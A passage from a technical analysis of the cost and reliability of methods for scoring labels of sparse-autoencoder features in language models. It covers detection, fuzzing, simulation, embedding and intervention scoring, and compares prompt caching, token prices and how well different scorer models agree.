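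*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* found that several models classified tweets more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets in the prompt helped them judge where one category ends and another begins. In detection, this help would be a flaw, because the score is supposed to measure how well the scorer does using the label alone. If four of the five contexts in a prompt mention football, a scorer may guess that the fifth, about cooking, is the odd one out even if the label is useless. Larger batches give more clues of this kind.

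Researchers could also put several labels in one prompt and check them all against the same random contexts. The tweet study tested something similar by having models code each tweet on up to 25 variables at once. Accuracy fell, and a control with an equally long prompt but only four variables showed that the number of variables caused the drop, not the length. Five contexts and one label per prompt is therefore a cautious choice, but until someone varies the batch size on actual features, it is hard to say how much larger batches could be without losing accuracy.

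### What prompt caching saves

Caching reduces the price of the repeated tokens instead of their number. If the provider charges a fraction $r$ of the normal price for cached tokens, the input for one feature costs as much as

$$T_{\text{cached}}(b) = r\,\frac{N}{b}\,S + N c$$

tokens at the full price. With $r = 0.1$, the repeated 11,900 tokens of the detection row cost as much as 1,190, and the total falls from 17,000 to 6,290, a saving of 63%. For fuzzing the saving is 65%.

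The discount and the batch size appear in the formula only as the ratio $r/b$, so a cache price of one tenth has the same effect as a batch ten times as large. The table shows this for detection on 100 contexts.

| Contexts per prompt | Calls per feature | Input tokens | Equivalent tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 64,600 | 11,050 |
| 5 | 20 | 17,000 | 6,290 |
| 10 | 10 | 11,050 | 5,695 |
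| 20 | 5 | 8,075 | 5,398 |
| 100 | 1 | 5,695 | 5,160 |

With caching, the input for one context per prompt costs about a third less than the paper's published figure for five contexts without caching, so a researcher worried about the effects of batching can avoid batching altogether. Going from five contexts to twenty with caching saves only 14%, so large batches are hardly worth the risk.

All-at-once simulation gains more, because 83% of its input is repeated. Its 104,900 tokens cost as much as 26,150 full-price tokens, a saving of 75%, which narrows detection's cost advantage from 6.2 times to 4.2 times. Token-by-token simulation saves 82% on input but nothing on its long replies, so with Claude its price for 100,000 features falls from $219,100 to about $97,000.

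Commercial providers have often required a minimum length of cached text for the discount, typically 1,024 tokens or more, and the 595 repeated tokens in a detection prompt are too few. Adding worked examples until the repeated part reaches 1,024 tokens would meet a 1,024-token minimum and still save money. A prompt with five contexts would then cost the same as 357 full-price tokens, compared with 850 for the shorter prompt without caching. The minimum does not apply on a researcher's own machine, where vLLM reuses short repeated beginnings too.

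### Embedding scores and the labels themselves

Embedding scoring is much cheaper than any of these methods. Paulo and colleagues count 4,000 input tokens for the 100 contexts used to score each feature. At their average price of $0.13 per million tokens, scoring 100,000 features costs about $50, roughly a twelfth of the price of detection with Llama. Their encoder had 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion gave no significant improvement. The cost could fall further because the encoder processes each context separately from the label. A single set of random contexts could therefore serve as the non-activating examples for every feature and would need to be encoded only once.

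Embedding scoring is cheaper but cruder, and it agreed less well with human ratings than detection or fuzzing did. Paulo and colleagues suggest using it to find poor labels so that researchers can improve them. Researchers could also use it to choose which features to score with detection. For example, embedding scores for 100,000 features followed by detection on the lowest-scoring quarter would cost about $200 with Llama, compared with $588 for detection on all of them.

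The paper gives a cost of $200 per million features for writing labels, with 40 contexts of 32 tokens for each label. This is hard to reconcile with its scoring table, which implies a price of $0.34 per million tokens for Llama. At that price, the 1,280 tokens of context per label would cost $435 per million features, before adding the instructions and the list of activation strengths. A cost of $200 would require a price of at most $0.16 per million input tokens, less than half the implied price.

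Labels are nevertheless a small part of the total cost. Detection on 100 contexts costs $5,880 per million features with Llama, about 29 times the paper's figure for the labels and more than ten times the $435. In the July 2024 post, labels cost more than scoring because the scoring price covered only five contexts. At the sample sizes EleutherAI used, scoring is nearly all of the cost, so a budget based on the post would wrongly treat it as the smaller expense.

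### Pricing detection in 2026

The token counts make it easy to update the detection price. For 100,000 features and 100 contexts each, detection reads 1,700 million tokens and writes 24 million. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are a provider's prices in dollars per million tokens, the cost is

$$C = 1{,}700\,p_{\text{in}} + 24\,p_{\text{out}}$$

With caching, the first term becomes $510\,p_{\text{in}} + 1{,}190\,p_{\text{cached}}$. The table applies the formula with and without caching to the two price pairs behind the 2025 paper and to two round-number examples that don't come from any provider's price list. Cached tokens are assumed to cost a tenth of the normal price.

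| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Detection, 100,000 features | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 / $0.40 (example) | $180 | $72 |
| $0.34 / $0.40 (Llama 70B, 2025 paper) | $588 | $223 |
| $1 / $5 (example) | $1,820 | $749 |
| $3 / $15 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 paper) | $5,460 | $2,247 |

Without caching, output accounts for less than 7% of the cost of detection even with Claude, so a researcher choosing a scorer for detection can largely ignore the output price.

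Detection costs more if the scorer reasons before it answers, as many newer models do, because providers charge for the reasoning as output. If a scorer writes 300 tokens of reasoning for each prompt of five contexts, detection needs 6,000 extra output tokens per feature. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, this raises the cost of 100,000 features from $1,820 to $4,820. Larger batches would spread the reasoning over more contexts, though a scorer may also write more when it has more to judge. Paulo and colleagues tried a reasoning step when writing labels and dropped it because it took much more time and computation without a significant gain in quality. They did not report the same test for scoring.

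Actual token counts are also likely to differ slightly from the published ones. The 2025 table uses the same counts for Llama and Claude, although the two models split text into tokens differently. The prompts may have changed too. According to EleutherAI's guide to delphi, the scripts for the paper are on a separate branch, and the current version may need slightly different usage. The simplest check is to run the scorer on a hundred features and replace the published counts in the formula with those on the provider's bill. At the paper's Llama prices, this test costs about 60 cents.

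## Open-weight models in place of commercial scorers

At the prices in the 2025 paper, fuzzing or detection costs about nine times as much with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as with Llama 70B. Researchers can also run Llama themselves, because its weights take up about 35 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter and fit on a single 48 GB graphics card. The saving is only worthwhile if the cheaper scorer gives nearly the same scores.

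### Llama and Claude as scorers

Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers. The table shows the median score for each, with the interquartile range across features in brackets. The simulation figures cover only 100 features.

| Kind of score | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
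| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

The two large models have the same median in fuzzing, and Llama 70B is slightly ahead in detection. EleutherAI had already found in 2024 that Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores for GPT-2 features. Two scorers with similar medians may still disagree on individual features, but there is no sign here that paying more improves detection or fuzzing scores.

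Only in simulation did Claude give noticeably higher scores, which Paulo and colleagues put down to simulation being the more complex task.

In most of EleutherAI's experiments, Llama 70B both wrote the labels and scored them, and a model might favour labels in its own style. The control tests in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), where one model also did both jobs, do not show how large this bias could be. Claude gave the labels the same median fuzzing score as Llama 70B did, which is some reassurance.

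### Smaller scorers

Llama 8B gave lower scores on all three tasks. Random labels score 0.51 in fuzzing and detection, so the margin over a random label was about a quarter smaller with Llama 8B in fuzzing and a sixth smaller in detection.

The size of this drop is uncertain because the 8B model's fuzzing and detection figures, including the ranges, are identical to those in a separate table where the 8B model wrote the labels. All six numbers could match by coincidence, but a copying error is also possible. EleutherAI's 2024 tests also found that smaller scorers gave lower scores to the same labels.

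*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) tested more model sizes on a related task. Each scorer read a label and a text, then rated how clearly the text expressed the label on a scale of 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) and 2 (clearly). The labels described features in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. About 288,000 ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the reference. The table shows how often each cheaper model matched GPT-4o and how many of its answers were usable.

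| Scorer | GPT-4o rated 0 | GPT-4o rated 1 | GPT-4o rated 2 | Average of 0 and 2 | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 42% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% | 74% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% | 84% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 91% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% | 86% | 88.6% |

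The average of the two clear classes is the nearest equivalent to balanced accuracy. By that measure, Llama 70B came closer to GPT-4o than GPT-4o mini did, and the 8B model came close to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was stricter and missed about a fifth of the clear matches, while Llama 70B found more of them but also accepted more texts that GPT-4o had rejected. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so some of the disagreements may be its errors.

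An error rate that looks small can produce many false matches when most texts don't match the label. GPT-4o gave a 0 to 243,233 texts and a 2 to only 19,716. Llama 8B disagreed on 18% of the zeros, or up to 44,000 texts, more than twice the number of clear matches. A researcher who used an 8B model to search a large body of text for matches would find mostly false ones. A detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating contexts is much less sensitive to this problem.

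Small models also waste calls by returning unusable answers. A researcher would need about a fifth more calls to get a usable answer from Llama 8B for every text, and nearly all of the 1B model's answers were unusable. GPT-4o mini, the commercial model in this test, dates from July 2024, so its results may not carry over to the small commercial models on sale in 2026.

### Comparing scores across scorers

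Scores depend on the scorer, so scores from different scorers are not directly comparable. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 70B to score two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, one with 131,000 features and one with 16,000. The larger dictionary scored 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, and the smaller one scored 0.73 and 0.70. Judging by the table above, the larger dictionary would score about 0.70 on both if a second team used Llama 8B. It would then look no better than the smaller one in detection, and worse in fuzzing.

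Using different scorers can make results hard to compare even within a single paper. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used the delphi library for detection, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring the 8B model's features and Llama 3.3 70B scoring the 70B model's features. Comparisons between labelling methods within each subject model are fair because they share a scorer, but a difference between the 8B and 70B results could come from either the features or the scorers.

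The ranking of labels carries over from one scorer to another better than the scores themselves do. EleutherAI found in 2024 that scores from scorers of different sizes correlated, so a label that did well with a small scorer tended to do well with a large one. *From Input to Output* (2026) measures this kind of agreement for two other scores, called Output and Functional, that also rely partly on a language model's judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, rescored 250 Gemma Scope features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already scored, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing the original scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the features, was 0.81 for Output and 0.65 for Functional.

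If the scores are normally distributed, correlations of that size mean the two models would rank a random pair of features in the same order about 81% of the time for Output and 73% for Functional. The models agreed on whether a score passed a fixed threshold 87% of the time for Output and 80% for Functional. That may be enough for choosing which labels to rewrite, but not for publishing a list of the ten best features.

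EleutherAI suggested using a calibration curve to convert one scorer's scores into another's. A researcher would score a few hundred features with both models, fit a curve that predicts the large model's score from the small one's, and apply it to the rest of the dictionary. At the 2025 prices, detection scoring with Claude costs about $17 for 300 features with 100 contexts each.

As a rough illustration, if a random label scores 0.51 with either Llama model, a straight line can be drawn through that point and the two models' median fuzzing scores. Each 0.01 above 0.51 on the 8B scale is then worth about 0.013 on the 70B scale, so an 8B score of 0.80 becomes about 0.89. This conversion corrects the average level, but it doesn't fix cases where the small scorer ranked two features in the wrong order. It also needs refitting whenever the choice of contexts or the dictionary changes, because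 either could change how the two scorers relate.

### Agreement between kinds of score

Detection and fuzzing scores agree only partly with the simulation scores they replace. In EleutherAI's 2024 post, the average of detection and fuzzing had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with simulation. When Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on 800 labels, the Pearson correlation with simulation was 0.74 for fuzzing and 0.46 for detection. Fuzzing and detection correlated at 0.74 with each other, so their average would correlate with simulation at about 0.64, close to the earlier result.

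Their comparison also included surprisal scoring, which measures how much a label helps a model predict the text of a context. For a context $x$ and label $z$, the scorer computes

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the fixed label "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should help more on activating contexts than on non-activating ones. This method needs log probabilities for the prompt, and the researchers used the base version of Llama 70B for it.

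The next table gives Spearman correlations. The first column of numbers shows agreement with simulation by Llama 70B on all 800 labels, the second shows agreement with simulation by Claude on 100 labels, and the last shows agreement with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | Llama simulation | Claude simulation | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | – | 0.60 |
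| Detection | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The two simulation columns cover different sets of labels. On the 100 labels that both models simulated, every correlation was higher with Claude than with Llama. For example, the correlation for fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the one for detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Llama's mistakes as a simulator therefore probably explain some of the disagreement between simulation and the cheaper scores.

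Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both test the scorer on individual tokens. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly every token, so the simulation score depends mainly on whether the scorer picks the right tokens as active, and much less on the activation strengths it predicts. Fuzzing tests almost the same thing, while detection tests only whole contexts.

In one of the paper's examples, the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", followed by a remark about tone, scored 0.90 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but such verbs appear in so many sentences that the label did not help it tell activating contexts from others.

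Fuzzing and simulation can still give very different scores. A label about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. Simulation required predicting which part of the address activated the feature, while fuzzing only required recognizing whether the marked text was in an address.

In the 2024 post, detection and fuzzing scores showed no correlation for labels written from random samples of activating contexts, and the scorer failed badly at spotting wrongly marked tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer. Chen found that language models are more accurate at fuzzing on features where a rule that only counts the marks is also more accurate, so some of the agreement between scorers may come from the marks instead of the label.

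### Agreement with human ratings

For the human comparison, people rated how well a label related to a context on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). Each label's rating was its average over at least five contexts, and the comparison covered 700 contexts in total.

Fuzzing had the highest correlation, but 81 labels are too few to separate the top three methods with confidence. The approximate 95% interval is 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. Surprisal and embedding scoring are clearly weaker. The top grade on the human scale also refers to tokens, which may favour a token-level method such as fuzzing.

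*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) supports the same order with a test that uses no labels. In intruder detection, an evaluator sees several contexts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. On 56 features, a language model's accuracy at this task had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy, 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

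These results support replacing simulation with fuzzing, but they don't show which score is best. van der Ben and colleagues, who used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, found that when they changed other parts of the process, detection was the steadiest of four scores and fuzzing was unreliable. Detection and fuzzing together cost about a third as much as all-at-once simulation with the same model, so a researcher can usually afford both.

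### Reading the answer from one token

A scorer gives the same answer whether it assigns "yes" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Paulo and colleagues believe that using token probabilities to distinguish these cases could improve detection and fuzzing scores.

The software puts one context in each prompt, asks whether it fits the label, and reads the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If $Y$ is the set of tokens that can begin a "yes" (with and without a capital letter, for example) and $N$ is the same for "no", the log odds for context $x$ are

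$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{n \in N} p(n \mid x)}$$

Log odds of 0 mean the scorer is undecided, and higher values mean a more confident yes. The researcher ranks all contexts by log odds. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating context ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

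Suppose a cautious scorer gives "yes" probabilities of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 to three activating contexts, and 0.35, 0.05 and 0.02 to three non-activating ones. If only probabilities above 0.5 count as yes, the scorer correctly classifies one activating context and all three non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. But the activating context has the higher probability in eight of the nine activating/non-activating pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

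Suppose a second scorer leans towards yes, with log odds higher by 1 than the first scorer's on every context. It classifies all the activating contexts correctly and one non-activating context incorrectly, so its balanced accuracy is higher, at 0.83. The AUROC is still 0.89 because the order of the contexts has not changed. Ranking by log odds therefore removes one cause of score differences between scorers, but it can't correct for a scorer that is worse at interpreting the text.

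Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" also avoids badly formatted answers. Even a small model that would have written something else gives some probability to each word, and software that runs the model directly can read both. With a commercial model, log probabilities for the reply are enough. Models that reason before answering are less suitable, because the first token of their reply is not the answer.

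Using one context per prompt loses the savings from batching, but with detection prompts like those of Paulo and colleagues, prefix caching more than makes up for this, as the earlier calculation showed. Software could also read the odds of 1 against 0 at each position of a batched reply, but each answer after the first would depend partly on the answers before it.

EleutherAI's guide to delphi describes the output of a standard run as F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), counts of right and wrong answers, and accuracy histograms. It does not mention log probabilities, so anyone who wants graded scores should check the scorer settings in the installed version.

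AUROC and accuracy are different scales. If the log odds of the two groups of contexts follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.72.

### Qwen and Mistral scoring each other's labels

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used log odds with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model scored only the labels the other had written. They did this to test bypass, a change to SAE training that removes the activations' highest-variance direction before training and adds it back afterwards.

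For each of eight subject models, they labelled 100 randomly chosen features and the 100 features whose removal damaged the model most. For each feature, the scorer judged up to 50 activating contexts and 50 random non-activating ones, each at most 33 tokens long. The first two columns of numbers below give the average AUROC for the random features in ordinary SAEs. The last two give the change from bypass for the 100 features whose removal did the most damage.

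| Subject model | Random features, Mistral scoring | Random features, Qwen scoring | Change from bypass, Mistral scoring | Change from bypass, Qwen scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.714 | +0.257 | +0.049 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.704 | +0.171 | +0.082 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.734 | +0.181 | +0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.791 | +0.188 | +0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.764 | +0.200 | +0.113 |
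| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.783 | −0.093 | −0.097 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.786 | −0.040 | −0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.777 | +0.007 | +0.030 |

Scores were higher for every subject model when Mistral did the scoring, by 0.035 on average. Because the two models swapped both the labeling and scoring jobs, this could mean that Mistral is the better scorer or that Qwen writes better labels. Separating these explanations would require each scorer to judge both sets of labels.

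Bypass changed the score in the same direction under both arrangements for all eight subject models, although the changes for the two Gemma models are too small to be sure of. The size of the change differed, though. For GPT-2, the improvement was five times as large with Mistral scoring as with Qwen, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Nearly all of that gap comes from the ordinary SAE, whose most important features scored 0.470 with Mistral and 0.665 with Qwen. With bypass, the scores were 0.727 and 0.715. A single scorer would have given the right direction for the comparison but an unreliable estimate of its size.

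Delisle and Tan also tested harder non-activating contexts, in which a feature with a similar direction was active. For the random features in ordinary SAEs, the average AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.677 with Mistral scoring and from 0.757 to 0.679 with Qwen scoring. Changing the contexts thus moved the average score two to three times as much as swapping the two models did, and with the harder contexts the two models' scores were nearly the same.

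## Intervention scoring on Gemma 2 9B

Unlike the other scores, intervention scoring tests whether a label describes how the feature affects the text the model writes next. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) illustrates an intervention with the input "My favorite color is". The model normally continues with "blue", but continues with "red" after a change to its internal activations.

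Paulo and colleagues used this idea to develop a method for scoring labels and tested it on SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. Their cost table omits the method, but they describe the procedure in enough detail to estimate its cost.

### Output features

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in natural language. Their example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Raising it makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text on which it is active has no simple description. It is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, which happens in many different sentences.

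They give two reasons for describing such features by their effects. First, an explainer only has to notice a simple pattern in the output, whereas describing the inputs means approximating everything the subject model computed before that point, which gets harder as models become more capable. Second, researchers who want to steer a model need evidence that the feature causes the behaviour in its label, and correlation with input text does not provide it.

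### From prompts to a score

The procedure for one feature has five steps:

1. Software samples 40 contexts of 64 tokens on which the feature is active, eight from each fifth of the range of activation strengths. It cuts each context off after the first token on which the feature is active. Ten of these prompts go to the explainer and 30 to scoring.
2. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, sees the ten prompts and the next tokens whose probability rose most when the feature was raised. It writes a short label for what the feature promotes.
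3. Software searches for the strength of intervention that changes the subject model's predictions by a chosen amount.
4. For each of the 30 scoring prompts, Gemma writes up to eight new tokens without the intervention and up to eight with it. The intervention adds to the feature's activation on the last token of the prompt and on every token after it.
5. The scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" and the label. Software records the probability that the scorer gives to the label.

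If $z$ is the label, $x$ a prompt, $i$ a text written with the intervention, $g$ a text written without it and $p_M$ the scorer's probability, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p_M(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $G_I(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the texts that the subject model could write from the prompt with and without the intervention. The score is the average rise in the label's log probability. In practice, Paulo and colleagues sample one text with the intervention and one without for each prompt, then average over the 30 prompts.

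For example, if the label is "reputation" and the prompt is "The firm has earned a", Gemma might normally continue with "profit in each of the last three years", and with the intervention, "good name among its customers". If the label's log probability is −6.0 after the normal text and −4.5 after the altered text, this prompt contributes 1.5, meaning the altered text made the label about 4.5 times as probable.

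Subtracting the value for normal text largely corrects for label length, since a long label has a low probability after any text. It also ensures that only what the intervention adds counts towards the score. This matters because the prompts are texts on which the feature was already active, so they may suggest the label even before the intervention.

A very strong intervention can make almost any feature look interpretable, because the model then produces the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they define as

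$$\sigma(I) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p(\cdot \mid x)$ and $p_I(\cdot \mid x)$ are the subject model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is 0 if they are identical. For a model that gave two words a probability of 50% each, a divergence of 0.25 corresponds to a shift to 81% and 19%, and a divergence of 0.5 to a shift to 90% and 10%.

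An intervention of the same strength affects the output more for some features than for others, so the software runs a binary search to find the right strength for each feature. It halves the range of possible strengths after each test and stops when the divergence is within 10% of the target.

### Estimating the cost

This estimate of the subject model's computing time covers one strength per feature and rests on these assumptions:

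- A graphics card runs all 30 prompts together, and each pass through Gemma 2 9B takes 0.05 seconds on average.
- The search needs ten tests. For weak interventions the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so a search that starts with a range ten times too wide needs at most eight, and ten leaves a margin.
- The software stores the computation for the start of each prompt, which the intervention does not affect, so each test recomputes only the last token.
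- The card costs $2 an hour, a round number that does not come from any provider's price list.

| Step | Passes per feature | Can features share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 | Yes, if they use the same prompts |
| Writing the normal text | 7 | Yes, if they use the same prompts |
| Searching for the strength | 10 | No |
| Writing the altered text | 7 | No |

Generating eight new tokens takes only seven extra passes because the pass over the prompt, or the last test of the search, gives the probabilities for the first token. The total is 25 passes, or 1.25 seconds per feature. Scoring 100,000 features takes about 35 hours on one card and costs $69. Each additional strength adds 17 passes and about $47, so testing three strengths would cost about $164.

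Normal text depends only on the prompt, so in principle the subject model could generate it once for all features. In this design, however, each feature has its own prompts, which end where that feature first becomes active. Some features could still share a prompt. In the dictionary that contains the reputation feature, about 51 features are active on an average token, and one prompt could serve all those that first become active there. But even perfect sharing would save at most eight of the 25 passes, because the altered text and the search are specific to each feature.

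The scorer's token use is easier to estimate. The worked examples in its prompt take roughly 200 tokens. Judging from these examples, each passage seems to include the prompt as well as the new text, so it would be about 40 tokens long if the cut leaves an average of 32 prompt tokens. The closing sentence and the label add about 20 more. For each feature, the scorer reads 60 texts of 260 tokens, or 15,600 tokens, and generates no text.

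That is slightly less than the 17,000 input tokens for detection on 100 contexts, and the scorer is a much smaller model. Scoring 100,000 features would cost $530 at $0.34 per million tokens, the price Paulo and colleagues appear to have used for Llama 70B. If the price falls in proportion to the model's size, scoring them with the 8B model would cost about $61. Prefix caching would reduce this further, to about $14 if the repeated worked examples were free. Researchers would need to run the scorer directly anyway, because they have to read the label's probability from inside the prompt.

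Under these assumptions, intervention scoring costs about $130 per 100,000 features, less than a quarter of the price of detection with Llama 70B. This figure depends heavily on batching. A program that handled one prompt at a time would need 750 passes per feature instead of 25. Since a card takes almost as long to process one short text as 30, the cost of running the subject model would rise from $69 to about $2,100.

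The compute needed for intervention scoring also grows with the size of the subject model, whereas detection takes nearly the same compute per feature for a small model and a large one. A subject model three times the size of Gemma 2 9B would take roughly three times as long per feature. Intervention scoring also requires access to the model's internal activations, so normally only the developer of a closed model can compute its scores.

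### Trained features, random features and fuzzing scores

Paulo and colleagues compared the trained features with those of a random SAE, which had 131,072 randomly drawn directions, 50 of them active on each token. The trained features scored higher, and the gap was larger for stronger interventions. To check the labels, the researchers also shuffled them among features of the same layer, and the correct labels scored higher than the shuffled ones. In the appendix on the procedure, they don't give the number of features used in these tests, only that they excluded any feature active on fewer than 200 of the 10 million sampled tokens.

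Scores were higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. The effects of random features were hard to interpret even in those layers.

Intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores in layer 32. The two scores had little correlation in the early layers, where intervention scores were low for almost every feature, or in layer 41, where the reason is less clear. Many features that would count as uninterpretable by their fuzzing scores therefore had effects that a label could describe.

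Leaving out intervention scores to save money can make output features look badly labelled. The reputation feature had a detection score of 0.6, not far above the 0.51 of a random label and below the lower quartile of 0.63 for the features on which Paulo's group tested its labelling methods. Its fuzzing score could be even lower. If the feature is active on the "a" in "The firm has earned a", a scorer given the label "words about reputation" would probably answer that "a" is wrongly marked. The label describes the feature's effect well, but both scores test whether it describes where the feature is active. A researcher who discards every feature below a detection or fuzzing threshold could therefore discard this one despite its good label.

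Fuzzing scores can't be used to predict intervention scores, because the correlation between them is weak and negative. A sensible compromise would be to compute intervention scores only for features with low fuzzing scores. For the lowest quarter of 100,000 features, this would cost about $33 on the estimate above. It would identify output features that look badly labelled only because of their fuzzing scores, but it would miss features whose labels fit the input well and describe the output wrongly.

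In the early layers, a low intervention score is weak evidence against a label because nearly all features score low there. Eight new tokens are also too few to show an effect that develops slowly, such as a change in the structure of an argument.

### A cheaper test with fixed prompts

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, replaced the probability of the label with a multiple-choice question. They steered the subject model with the target feature and with two random features, then gave a judge model the label and the three sets of text. The label passes if the judge picks the text generated by steering with the target feature. A useless label would pass about a third of the time.

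Each set contains 12 short texts, from three prompts at four strengths each. The prompts are neutral, such as "I think" and "We", and are the same for every feature. Two strengths raise the feature and two lower it, at KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. The researchers also tried a divergence of 1 on 800 features of Gemma 2 2B. The results were similar, but the text degenerated. For example, a feature for purchasing made the model repeat "purchase" again and again.

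| | Paulo and colleagues | Gur-Arieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 30, chosen for each feature | 3, the same for all features |
| Altered text per feature | 240 tokens per strength | 300 tokens over four strengths |
| Normal text per feature | 240 tokens | None |
| Text from random features | None | 600 tokens |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 8B base, 60 readings | GPT-4o mini, one call |
| Result for one label | A number | Right or wrong |

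Fixed prompts let features share more of the work. The software needs to compute the subject model's normal predictions for the three prompts only once for the whole dictionary. It can also take the random features' text from other features in the test, since it has to generate that text anyway. Each feature then needs only its own 12 texts, which would cost about $38 per 100,000 features on Gemma 2 9B under the same assumptions about speed and search. Generating new text for two random features each time would triple that to about $113.

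For each label, the judge reads 36 short texts, its instructions and the label itself, roughly 1,700 tokens in total, and replies in about 50. At GPT-4o mini's July 2024 prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, judging 100,000 labels would cost about $29. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini to keep costs down because the prompts were long. They compared its answers with those of three graduate students on 100 features, and the results supported using the model in place of human judges.

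The evaluation covered 12,160 features: 4,160 from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B, 2,880 from GPT-2 small and 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature had at least eight labels from different methods. The steered text depends on the feature and not on the label, so comparing more labels requires only more calls to the judge. The roughly 100,000 judgements would cost less than $30 at the prices above.

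Fixed prompts also remove the need for activating contexts, so the test can include features that never activated in the sampled text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-centric labels to write prompts for 1,850 apparently dead features of Gemma 2 2B, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream (the main channel between layers) and 9% of those in the MLP layers.

### The cost of labels based on output

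The same paper tests two ways of writing labels from a feature's effect on the output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and gives the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange raises the feature's activation while the model processes 32 random texts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

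Labels from activating contexts passed the multiple-choice test 49.2% of the time for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange (95% intervals of about ±2 points). Labels from activating contexts were usually better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combining the methods gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 9B takes $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations with activating contexts, $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ with VocabProj and $4.1 \times 10^{14}$ with TokenChange. These figures exclude the explainer. TokenChange's figure is the lowest, but it appears to cover only one feature. The figure for activating contexts is for 3.2 million tokens, or about $4.7 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token. At that rate, TokenChange's total is enough for fewer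 than 9,000 tokens, which is about what it takes to run 32 texts of 128 tokens through the model twice.

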